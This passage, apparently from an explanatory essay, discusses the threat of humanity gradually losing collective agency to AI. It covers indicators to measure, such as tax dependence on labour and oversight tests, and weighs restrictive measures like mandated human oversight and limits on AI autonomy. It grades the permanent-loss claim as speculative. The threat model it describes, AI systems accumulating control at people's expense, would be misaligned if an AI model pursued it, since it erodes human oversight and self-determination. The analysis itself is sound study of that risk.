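The first would be easy to track. In the United States, individual income taxes and payroll taxes brought in about 84% of federal revenue in the 2024 fiscal year. Some of that was tax on investment income, but most was tax on people's work, so the government still depends heavily on people having jobs. The third resembles airport security tests in which software inserts fake images of weapons into baggage scans to see whether staff notice them.

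None of these indicators has an obvious danger level, and Kulveit and colleagues leave open where to set thresholds for action. There is still good reason to start collecting the data soon, because nobody can detect a decline without knowing the earlier level. One specialist in Saeri and colleagues' poll expected the loss of human agency to be neglected over the next five years, although the best chances to prevent the worst outcomes might fall within that time.

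Restricting AI has greater drawbacks than measurement does. Kulveit and colleagues discuss requiring human oversight, limiting AI's autonomy in some areas and taxing the revenue it generates. They acknowledge that such measures could sacrifice some of AI's benefits, that companies might evade them, and that they may work poorly unless many countries adopt them together.

### Grading the fear

People could lose their collective autonomy, and with it much of their agency. The mechanism is clear enough to study, but evidence supports only its early steps. Nobody has measured how much influence people have lost to AI so far, or compared it with what they had already lost to large companies and distant governments. If the argument is right, the loss would affect nearly everyone and might be permanent. Few people would endorse it if they understood it, though some might accept Krook's guardian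 in exchange for a long and comfortable life.

AI companies rely on AI to build and check new models, and workers in some firms have moved from doing tasks to supervising software. Competition may also be pushing organisations to give up more human control than they would like, and some workers may be losing bargaining power. Both effects are plausible but unmeasured. The claim that humanity will permanently lose its say is speculative because it depends on a chain of reinforcing losses that nobody has observed.
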